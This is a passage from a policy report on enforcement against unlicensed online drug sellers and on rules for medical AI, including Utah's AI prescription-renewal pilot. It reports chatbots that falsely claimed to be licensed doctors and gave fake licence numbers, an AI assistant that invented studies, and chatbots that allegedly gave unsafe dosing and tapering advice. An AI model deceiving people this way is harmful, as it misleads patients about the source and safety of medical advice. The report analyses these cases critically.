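Illegal online pharmacies are a closer parallel to peptide sellers. In the early 2010s, many of them advertised through spam email. As at Medvi, affiliates attracted customers, often for a 40% commission, while a central organization took payment and shipped the pills. The largest networks had revenues of tens of millions of dollars a year.

In 2011 computer scientists traced this business from the email to the delivery, placing test orders with cards whose bank records they could see. They were looking for a part that sellers would struggle to replace. Website names cost as little as a dollar, and thousands of companies could host the sites. But three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study, which included fake watches and pirated software as well as drugs. When sellers changed banks over the next four months, they nearly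 always moved to another bank in the same small group.

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, explain why banks are hard to replace. A seller can get a new website address in minutes for a few dollars, but a new bank account for card payments may take weeks. Banks also commonly hold back about 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. A pharmacy with $20 million a year in card sales could therefore lose about $1 million if its bank closed the account. At one large online pharmacy, card payments brought in more than 95% of the revenue.

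By then, companies whose products the websites were copying had started to use this weakness. As Krebs on Security (2012) describes, researchers made test purchases and entered the results in a database run by an anti-counterfeiting group, and the companies used those results to complain to Visa. Card-network contracts forbid merchants to sell goods that are illegal in the buyer's country, so Visa could demand that the seller's bank act. A bank that didn't act faced fines and, in the worst case, could lose the right to open merchant accounts.

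McCoy and his co-authors studied the effects of roughly 170 complaints by trying to place 676 orders with 25 pharmacy networks and 15 sellers of pirated software over about two years and comparing the orders with the complaint dates. One software company persistently complained about every account it could find, and the researchers concluded that this had devastated the trade in pirated software paid for by card. Drug companies were less thorough, and many pharmacy networks survived, though some closed and others lost orders or turned to riskier ways of taking payment.

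Overall, 32% of the attempted pharmacy orders and 45% of the software orders failed before a bank authorized them. These figures exaggerate the damage to sellers, since some had learned to recognize test purchases and refused them. The study also ended in 2012, so it does not show how long the effects lasted, and it measured payments rather than how many people took unapproved drugs.

Sellers now have more ways to be paid, including cryptocurrency and payment apps, but many customers would find these less convenient or trustworthy than a card. Enforcement through brand owners also doesn't cover every drug. Eli Lilly has good reason to complain about retatrutide, but no company has an approved brand of BPC-157 to protect.

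Banks can also cut off people who have done nothing wrong. From 2013, the US Justice Department's Operation Choke Point pressed banks over payments for merchants the department considered likely to commit fraud. Critics said that lawful businesses lost their accounts without a hearing, and the department ended the programme in 2017. Test purchases are better grounds for closing an account because they show what a particular merchant sold.

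### Google's advertisements

In August 2011 Google agreed to forfeit $500 million for letting Canadian online pharmacies advertise to Americans. Importing prescription drugs from these pharmacies was generally illegal, and the government said Google had known about the problem since 2003. The sum covered what Google earned from the advertisements and what the pharmacies earned from their American customers.

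In February 2010, while under investigation, Google had already begun accepting advertisements only from pharmacies with a US accreditation. The economists Matthew Chesnes, Weijia Dai and Ginger Jin studied the effect using records of people's clicks. Pharmacies that lost their advertisements got fewer visits overall. Those with some other accreditation recovered part of the loss because people found them in the ordinary search results. Pharmacies with no accreditation lost the most, and their visits from ordinary search results fell too.

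People therefore did not simply scroll down to the riskiest sites. But people who click on a site do not always buy from it, and some who stopped visiting foreign pharmacies may have gone without a medicine because they could not afford American prices. The policy was also relatively easy to apply because one company dominated online search. Peptide sellers now rely heavily on influencers, whose posts are harder to identify than paid advertisements.

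### Warning letters and prosecutions

Most peptide sellers who hear from the FDA get only a letter. Whoriskey checked 14 companies that had received one since December 2024 for selling retatrutide. In May 2026, 11 of them were still advertising retatrutide or other unapproved peptides, and eight were still selling retatrutide. A month after the FDA wrote to one of the companies, Pink Pony Peptides, a woman associated with it assured customers on TikTok that it was "still in action".

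The letters may have had some effect, since six of the 14 companies had stopped selling retatrutide. But there was no comparison with companies that had not received a letter, some of which would also have stopped. A company that appears to have closed may also have reopened under another name. Even if the letters caused all six to stop, that is a small change in a market with more than 100 sellers.

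In 2022 Pieter Cohen and colleagues reported in *JAMA* on 31 dietary supplements that the FDA had sent warning letters about because they contained prohibited drugs. The manufacturers had recalled only one. About six years after the letters, nine were still on sale, and more than half of those still contained a prohibited drug. By contrast, the Federal Trade Commission, which sent hundreds of letters about false COVID-19 claims, said that most recipients quickly corrected them. A clinic can easily delete a sentence from its website, but a peptide company that obeyed the FDA would have to give up its main product. A letter probably works best on a business that has a reputation to protect and could survive without the offending product or claim.

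Prosecution is more serious but slow and rare. The FDA first warned the owner of Paradigm Peptides in 2022. The company replied that its products were not for human use, and it kept operating. The FDA sent another letter two years later. Prosecutors filed charges in October 2025, about three years after the first warning. In February 2026, they charged a Florida man with selling retatrutide. If that was the only such case among more than 100 sellers, each seller's chance of prosecution was below 1%.

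Joseph Daval, a former FDA lawyer, told Whoriskey that the agency needs to be able to act without going through the Justice Department and would have to hire many more lawyers to create a credible deterrent. His view is plausible, but nobody seems to have studied whether prosecuting one peptide seller deters others.

Evidence from other online drug sales suggests that shutting down some sellers often doesn't reduce trade for long. In November 2014, police in the United States and Europe shut down several large drug markets on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' locations. David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni found that activity on the remaining markets had largely recovered within about two months. Buyers and sellers still wanted to trade and could easily open accounts elsewhere.

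### Which parts of the business AI leaves scarce

Across these cases, enforcement had the most effect when it removed something many sellers shared and could not quickly replace, such as a main supplier or a willing bank, and the least when it targeted pharmacies, websites and individual sellers that others could easily replace. The 1995 closures show that removing even a hard-to-replace supplier may disrupt the trade for only a few months.

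AI changes which things are hard to replace.

| What a seller needs | Can AI provide it? | Who could withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Website and advertising text | Yes, very cheaply | Almost nobody |
| An audience | Only partly | A few search and social media companies |
| Card payments | No, but it can help with applications | Banks and card networks |
| The drug | No | Factories, which are numerous for peptides |
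| Delivery | No | Postal services, couriers and customs |
| Prescriptions, where the seller uses them | Mostly not | Clinicians and the platforms that employ them |

Payment looks like the most promising place to act against online sellers. A bank that may be fined has a reason to check its customers, and Kraakman thought an effective gatekeeper needs such a reason. But banks rely partly on documents when deciding whether to accept a merchant, and AI makes convincing documents easier to produce. A test purchase is harder to fool with documents, because the bank can see where the money went and the investigator can test what arrived.

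Few facilities can make personalised vaccines like the one for Conyngham's dog, but many Chinese factories make peptides. If two of those factories supplied half the American market, closing them might work as well as the 1995 action did, but nobody has published their market shares. US officials would also need China's help, and the fentanyl ban suggests that production could then move to another country.

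Sellers cannot easily do without shipping, but it is hard to police because a vial of peptide is small and customs officers must find it among millions of lawful parcels. Officers can search far more effectively when they know which senders to look for, so information from test purchases could help them as well as the banks.

AI may also shorten the time sellers need to recover. The sellers in all these studies had to find new suppliers, banks and customers largely on their own. An AI agent can search for suppliers, write to them and prepare applications around the clock. If that had halved the recovery time after the 1995 closures, the benefit would also have halved, from about four and a half months' worth of avoided hospital admissions to just over two. No study has yet compared how quickly sellers recover with and without AI.

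## Evidence on rules for AI and on faster lawful access

Besides pursuing sellers, governments can regulate the AI systems that sellers and patients use, or make lawful routes quick and cheap enough that fewer people want to go around them. Most of these responses are less than two years old, and nobody seems to have measured whether any of the new ones reduces circumvention. The grades below mostly reflect the more modest test of whether a response achieves its immediate aim.

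| Response | Evidence so far | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' limits on medical advice | Tests of models' answers | Early data |
| Laws against AI posing as a clinician | A state lawsuit and a reporter's test | In force, effect unmeasured |
| Looser FDA rules on decision-support software | None | In force, effect unmeasured |
| Licences for clinical AI | Studies of human licensing only | Proposal only |
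| Duties on companies that provide AI agents | Legal argument | Proposal only |
| Prescription renewal by AI | Five months of results from Utah | Early data |
| Expanded access and right to try | Approval rates and numbers of users | Measured use |
| Routes for treatments made for one patient | Individual cases | Early data |
| Cheaper GLP-1 drugs | Company estimates | Effect unmeasured |
| AI for regulators | Staff accounts and detection studies | Early data |

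### Developers' own limits on medical advice

In October 2025 OpenAI revised its usage policy to bar "tailored advice that requires a license", including medical advice, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. Some news outlets took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop discussing health, but OpenAI replied that the model's behaviour had not changed. Within three months it announced ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their own health data, according to Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win*. Under Anthropic's policy, businesses that use Claude to give the public medical guidance must have a qualified professional review it.

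These policies mainly affect what businesses build. A person who asks a chatbot about a dose gets whatever answer the model's training produces, and in Jamil and Schmitt's test most such conversations included an unsafe answer. Sonali Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 that the share of models' answers to medical questions that included a disclaimer had fallen from 26% in 2022 to less than 1%.

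It isn't clear that stricter limits would protect people. Someone ChatGPT refuses to help might see a doctor, but might also ask a worse model or a stranger on Reddit. Researchers have counted refusals and unsafe answers but haven't tracked what users did next.

Lawsuits could give developers a stronger reason to set limits. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They say this amounted to practising medicine without a licence. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports the same accusation in another lawsuit. If courts accept it, developers would become gatekeepers in Kraakman's sense, with a financial reason to prevent harm, but they might also refuse questions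 they could have answered safely.

### Laws against AI that poses as a clinician

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed health professionals. The ban covers what a system tells users and how its owner advertises it. According to a summary by ETO AGORA, each use of a forbidden term counts as a separate violation, and licensing boards can ask a court for an injunction. The California Board of Psychology has told its licensees that an AI system that presents itself this way is practising without a licence. Staff at the Medical Board of California planned to help create an enforcement code for the law, according to the board's *Legislative Analysis* (2025). No board appears to have announced a case under the law yet.

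On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI site lets users talk to invented characters. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) relies on a much older kind of law, the state's ordinary ban on unlicensed medical practice. Under that ban, the board does not have to show that anyone was injured.

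The lawsuit did not quickly stop other chatbots from posing as licensed doctors. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes a reporter's test of ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots a month later. The reporter chose or described a doctor character where necessary, and on five of the sites the character gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number. There was no similar test from before the lawsuit, so some sites may have improved during that month.

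Seven states have gone further and banned AI therapy chatbots, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). These laws and AB 489 deal with therapy and deception, and would do little about most of the regulatory evasion in the peptide market. Buyers who ask ChatGPT how to mix a vial already know that it isn't a doctor. AB 489 may not cover Medvi's invented doctors either, because they advertised a drug, not an AI system.

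### Software that the FDA no longer reviews

Since 2016, federal law has exempted some software from the FDA's medical device rules if it advises health professionals and they can check the reasons for its advice. The FDA at first read the exemption narrowly, but on January 6, 2026 it issued guidance that relaxed its position, including on some software that gives a doctor a single recommendation instead of a list of options. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) expect many tools that suggest diagnoses or take medical histories to reach clinics without FDA review.

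They worry most about AI that works alone and calls a doctor only for difficult cases. This depends on the AI recognizing which cases are difficult, and they argue that AI is much worse at admitting uncertainty than at passing exams. They also want studies of how AI should hand a patient over to a doctor, who could miss a problem if given too little information or too much. Companies hold most of the data these studies would need.

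Reason, by contrast, credits the guidance with a burst of new products that could cut costs and catch disease earlier. Its examples are mostly product announcements from the first weeks after the change, which show that companies responded but not that patients benefited. Nobody seems to have compared patients' results before and after the guidance.

### Should AI need a licence?

In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, the physician Eric Bressman (2026) proposes licensing clinical AI in much the same way as clinicians. Bressman argues that the FDA's device rules suit a program that reads one kind of scan, whereas a generative model can interpret blood tests, choose doses and counsel patients. A licence would combine national entry standards with continued supervision. Bressman does not think a medical exam would be an adequate test, because models that pass one can still invent facts, flatter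 users or give different answers to the same question.

There is some evidence that licensing people works. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues compared American states and cities that began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and found that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by about 7%. But developers replace AI models every few months, much faster than a midwife's skills change, so regulators would have to decide how large an update requires a new test. Testing every update could keep patients on an inferior model, but a licence that covered all updates would soon apply to a system nobody had examined.

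Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* outline a version of licensing that Utah officials are considering, in which the FDA would evaluate a model's training and the state would supervise a "digital residency". Licensing would give patients a safer choice, but it would not stop someone from using an unlicensed model for advice on an unapproved drug.

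### Purchases by anonymous AI agents

Rules for sellers and buyers usually assume that somebody can find out who took part in a sale. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Private Again* that AI agents could prevent this by browsing, paying and taking delivery for a person they never identify. When authorities pursued Silk Road, an online drug market that used Bitcoin, they could demand identification where people exchanged bitcoins for ordinary money. An agent could hide its user at every stage of a purchase, so no single stage would be a good place to require identification.

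The article suggests two alternatives. Companies that provide agents could keep records and release them only on a judge's order, or insurance or a compensation fund could pay victims without anyone identifying the wrongdoer. The article mainly concerns discrimination law, where anonymity protects shoppers from biased sellers but also makes bias impossible to prove.

For medicines, the argument is weaker in one respect because regulators mostly pursue sellers, and an investigator can make a test purchase from a website even if all its other customers are anonymous. A lawful pharmacy also needs a prescription naming the patient, and can refuse to deal with agents. Records held by agent companies would not help if buyers ran an open model on their own computers. A compensation fund would need money from a source other than sellers who vanish.

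Anonymity could do more damage after a drug turns out to be unsafe. Clinics knew which patients had received the New England Compounding Center's steroid. If agents had bought the vials for unnamed customers, officials could only have issued a general warning. There is no evidence yet that many people buy drugs this way.

### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah began testing whether AI can make a decision that the law normally reserves for licensed clinicians. In the pilot, a chatbot from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The parties signed the contract in October 2025, although it is titled *Draft Agreement* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). It runs for 12 months and allows one extension of up to a year.

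A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. Doctronic checks a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If the answers fit its guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to a pharmacy. Otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new treatment or change a dose.

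The original list had 192 drugs and excluded controlled substances and injections. It included blood thinners and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms, so missing a change in a patient's health could be serious. Utah has since removed one drug from the list.

Doctors check every Doctronic renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy, and from then on they check only 5% to 10% of renewals each month. If Doctronic renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% were inappropriate, there would be ten inappropriate renewals a month, and a 5% sample would contain one every two months on average.

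### The first five months

Utah published results in May 2026, while doctors were still checking every case. Doctronic had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. For the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

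Doctronic referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered 31% of those referrals too cautious. So out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended about six renewals that the first doctor questioned and referred about nine requests that it could have renewed.

The 97% agreement rate is probably too high. A second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could raise the rate but not lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case from the information that the AI had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a symptom and the chatbot did not ask about it, the doctor would probably have missed it too. Utah has started an independent evaluation.

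Doctronic's contract lists agreement with doctors as a measure but sets no pass mark. In a later Utah pilot with the company Legion, the pass mark is doctors' agreement with more than 98% of Legion's decisions in the first stage and more than 99% in the second, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Neither of Doctronic's figures for renewals would meet that standard if the state calculated them in the same way.

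After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious harm, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Even if the first stage covered 250 patients without a serious incident, the true rate of such incidents could still be more than 1%. That result would also come from AI and doctors working together, not AI alone. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, though users had praised the round-the-clock service and choice of languages.

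An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses. The office thought its safeguards made harm to "typical users" unlikely, but that group doesn't include people trying to get around a prescriber. Results from honest patients therefore show little about how well Doctronic would resist deception.

The best argument for the pilot is that the existing check on prescription renewals is often weak. Doctronic points out that clinicians commonly renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. An AI that asks every patient about side effects might well do better than a hurried doctor, but the pilot has no comparison group of patients who renewed in the usual way.

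### Objections to the pilot

The state's doctors learned of the pilot after it had begun. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending it immediately, warning that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused because doctors were still approving every renewal. The board and the department later set up a joint working group. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

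Bressman objects that companies choose their own benchmarks, persuade a regulator to accept them, and release the product before studying its performance. Doctors have a financial interest in keeping AI out of prescribing, but his criticism doesn't depend on that interest. The Doctronic contract broadly fits his description, since the company wrote the safety plan and proposed the list of drugs. However, the state negotiated changes, and the first stage is cautious.

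He also doubts that the pilot is legal, arguing that Doctronic is a medical device under the FDA's own guidance. Utah and Doctronic reply that prescribing is part of medical practice, which states regulate, and Reason likewise treats the product as low-risk software. Bressman seems to have the better argument about risk, because the software authorizes pharmacies to supply drugs, which goes beyond providing information. The legal question may remain theoretical, since the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

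TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-law professor, also worries that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if an error injures a patient, and that a company may greatly expand a system after a regulator has accepted a modest version. Utah says it has since had the liability terms clarified.

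ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Utah added three pilots in October 2026, including one for first prescriptions of acne treatments. The acne service, from Nolla Health, starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The state has about 40 more proposals to consider.

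Doctronic charged about $4 for a prescription renewal at launch. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle hopes to add GLP-1 drugs once the system has proved safe. A cheap and careful AI prescriber might attract people who now buy from unlicensed websites. But companies that earn money from prescriptions would also have a reason to approve more of them, and Doctronic's other founder has said the company can "tune the system" where it was too cautious. If several states licensed competing systems, patients could look for the most lenient one, just as researchers can look for a lenient ethics board.

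### Expanded access and the right to try

Seriously ill patients who cannot join a trial can already seek an unapproved drug lawfully through expanded access. Their doctor asks the company for the drug and, if it agrees, asks the FDA for permission. GAO found that the FDA allowed 99% of nearly 5,800 requests between 2012 and 2015 and usually answered emergency requests within hours. An ethics board must normally agree too, although one member can approve a request for a single patient.

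The FDA's approval rate makes access look easier than it is, because patients whom the company turns down usually never reach the FDA and are not counted. Gounder, in *Medical freedom is a market, and it is selling you control*, identifies companies' refusal to supply the drug as the main obstacle, along with cost and manufacturing. A company may have only enough of the drug for its trial, or may worry that a death outside the trial will complicate the drug's approval.

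The federal right-to-try law of 2018 removed the requirement for FDA permission and ethics review for patients with life-threatening illnesses, if the drug had passed a Phase 1 trial. Very few patients have used it. This is unsurprising, because if the FDA allows 99% of 1,000 requests, removing its veto helps at most ten people, apart from the time saved. Patients who use right to try also don't get advice from FDA reviewers. FDA officials told Congress in 2017 that reviewers had recommended changes, such as a safer dose, to about a tenth of requests.

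The Goldwater Institute, which campaigned for the 2018 law, now wants Congress to extend the idea to treatments made for individual patients. Gounder objects that families would still have to pay, companies could still refuse to supply the treatments, and nobody would have to collect data. She compares the proposal with the expanded-access programme that gave more than 100,000 Americans plasma from people who had recovered from COVID-19. The programme had no control group, and she says it is still uncertain whether the plasma helped anyone.

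That goes too far, because other researchers did run randomized trials. In a British trial of more than 11,000 hospital patients, 24% died whether or not they received plasma. In an American trial of about 1,200 people treated earlier in the illness, 2.9% of those given plasma were hospitalized, compared with 6.3% of the others. But her main point still holds, because trials were needed to find out who benefited.

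### Treatments made for one patient

The FDA has moved quickly when a treatment is for one dying patient. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated KJ Muldoon, a baby with a genetic disease that lets poisonous ammonia build up in the blood. A large team designed and made a gene-editing drug for his mutation within six months, and the FDA authorized it under expanded access in about a week. After treatment, KJ could eat more protein and take less of another medicine, although this is evidence from only one patient.

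That November, Prasad and Makary described a "plausible mechanism" route for such treatments, and the FDA later issued draft guidance. A developer would need to know the biological cause of the disease, aim the treatment at that cause, show that the treatment hit its target, and compare the patient's progress with the usual course of the disease. If the treatment succeeded in several patients, the FDA could approve the method for others who need slightly different versions, and the developer would have to keep collecting data.

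This route could suit someone with Conyngham's skills and a sick relative, if a doctor and a manufacturer agreed to help. But it works best for genetic diseases with a single known cause and a predictable course, and much less well for cancer and ageing, which interest many people who design or buy experimental treatments.

### Does lawful access shrink the grey market?

Expanded access and right to try are irrelevant to most peptide buyers. Few people who want retatrutide have a disease without an approved treatment, since tirzepatide is already on sale. For most of these buyers, lawful access would mean a lower price for an approved drug or earlier approval of retatrutide.

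GLP-1 drugs should be a good test, because their supply and price have both changed sharply. In August 2025, months after the shortages ended, Novo Nordisk estimated that about a million Americans were still using compounded versions. Novo had an interest in a high estimate, but Medvi's sales that year also suggest that demand remained strong. Many customers presumably chose compounded versions because they were cheaper, not because pharmacies had run out of the branded drugs.

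In November 2025 Novo cut the monthly price of Wegovy for people paying cash from $499 to $349. If price was the main obstacle, some people using copies should have switched. No study seems to have measured how many did, or whether any of them had been buying from unlicensed websites. Sales figures alone could not establish this, because the lower price would also attract new customers. The arrival of retatrutide makes the effect of price even harder to judge, because some people want it for its greater strength and would not accept cheaper semaglutide instead.

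Older cases give some reason to think that lawful access reduces evasion. The AIDS buyers' clubs lost customers when pharmacies began to sell effective drugs. In Australia, where FixHepC had helped patients import generic hepatitis C drugs, the government began to subsidize the brand-name versions in March 2016. Patients then paid at most about A$38 a month, and more than 30,000 people started treatment that year. Few of them would have had much reason to import the drugs, though there is no reliable count of how many would have done so without the subsidy.

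Both cases involved lawful drugs at least as good as the ones people had been getting elsewhere. Lower prices for approved drugs will probably attract people who buy copies to save money, but they will have less effect on people who want a drug that no company has finished testing.

### AI for regulators

Regulators can also use AI to speed up lawful access to drugs. In May 2025 the FDA completed a trial of AI among its scientific reviewers, and one reviewer reported doing in minutes work that had taken three days. In June the agency gave all its staff an AI assistant called Elsa. CNN reported in July that some employees said Elsa had invented studies, though newer models may do this less. The FDA does not seem to have published a comparison of the speed or accuracy of reviews with and without Elsa.

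Even a much faster FDA review would shorten only one stage of getting a drug to patients. A standard review takes about ten months. If AI halved that for a drug that took ten years to develop, patients would get it about 4% sooner. Five months can matter a great deal to someone who is seriously ill, but most people tempted to go around the FDA are waiting mainly for the trials.

In September 2025 the FDA said it was using AI to find misleading drug advertisements, and it soon sent thousands of letters. The letters show how much the agency can send, but not whether fewer people saw or believed such advertisements.

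Researchers have produced the best-measured results on finding sellers. Tim Mackey and colleagues used machine learning to search 619,937 tweets from 2015 that mentioned common opioids. They found 1,778 that advertised illegal sales, about three in every thousand. Most contained links, but only 46 links still worked when the team checked them, and those led to seven websites. The team did not test whether closing those sites would have reduced sales, and sellers could have opened others. But the search narrowed the tweets to a list that one investigator could check by hand.
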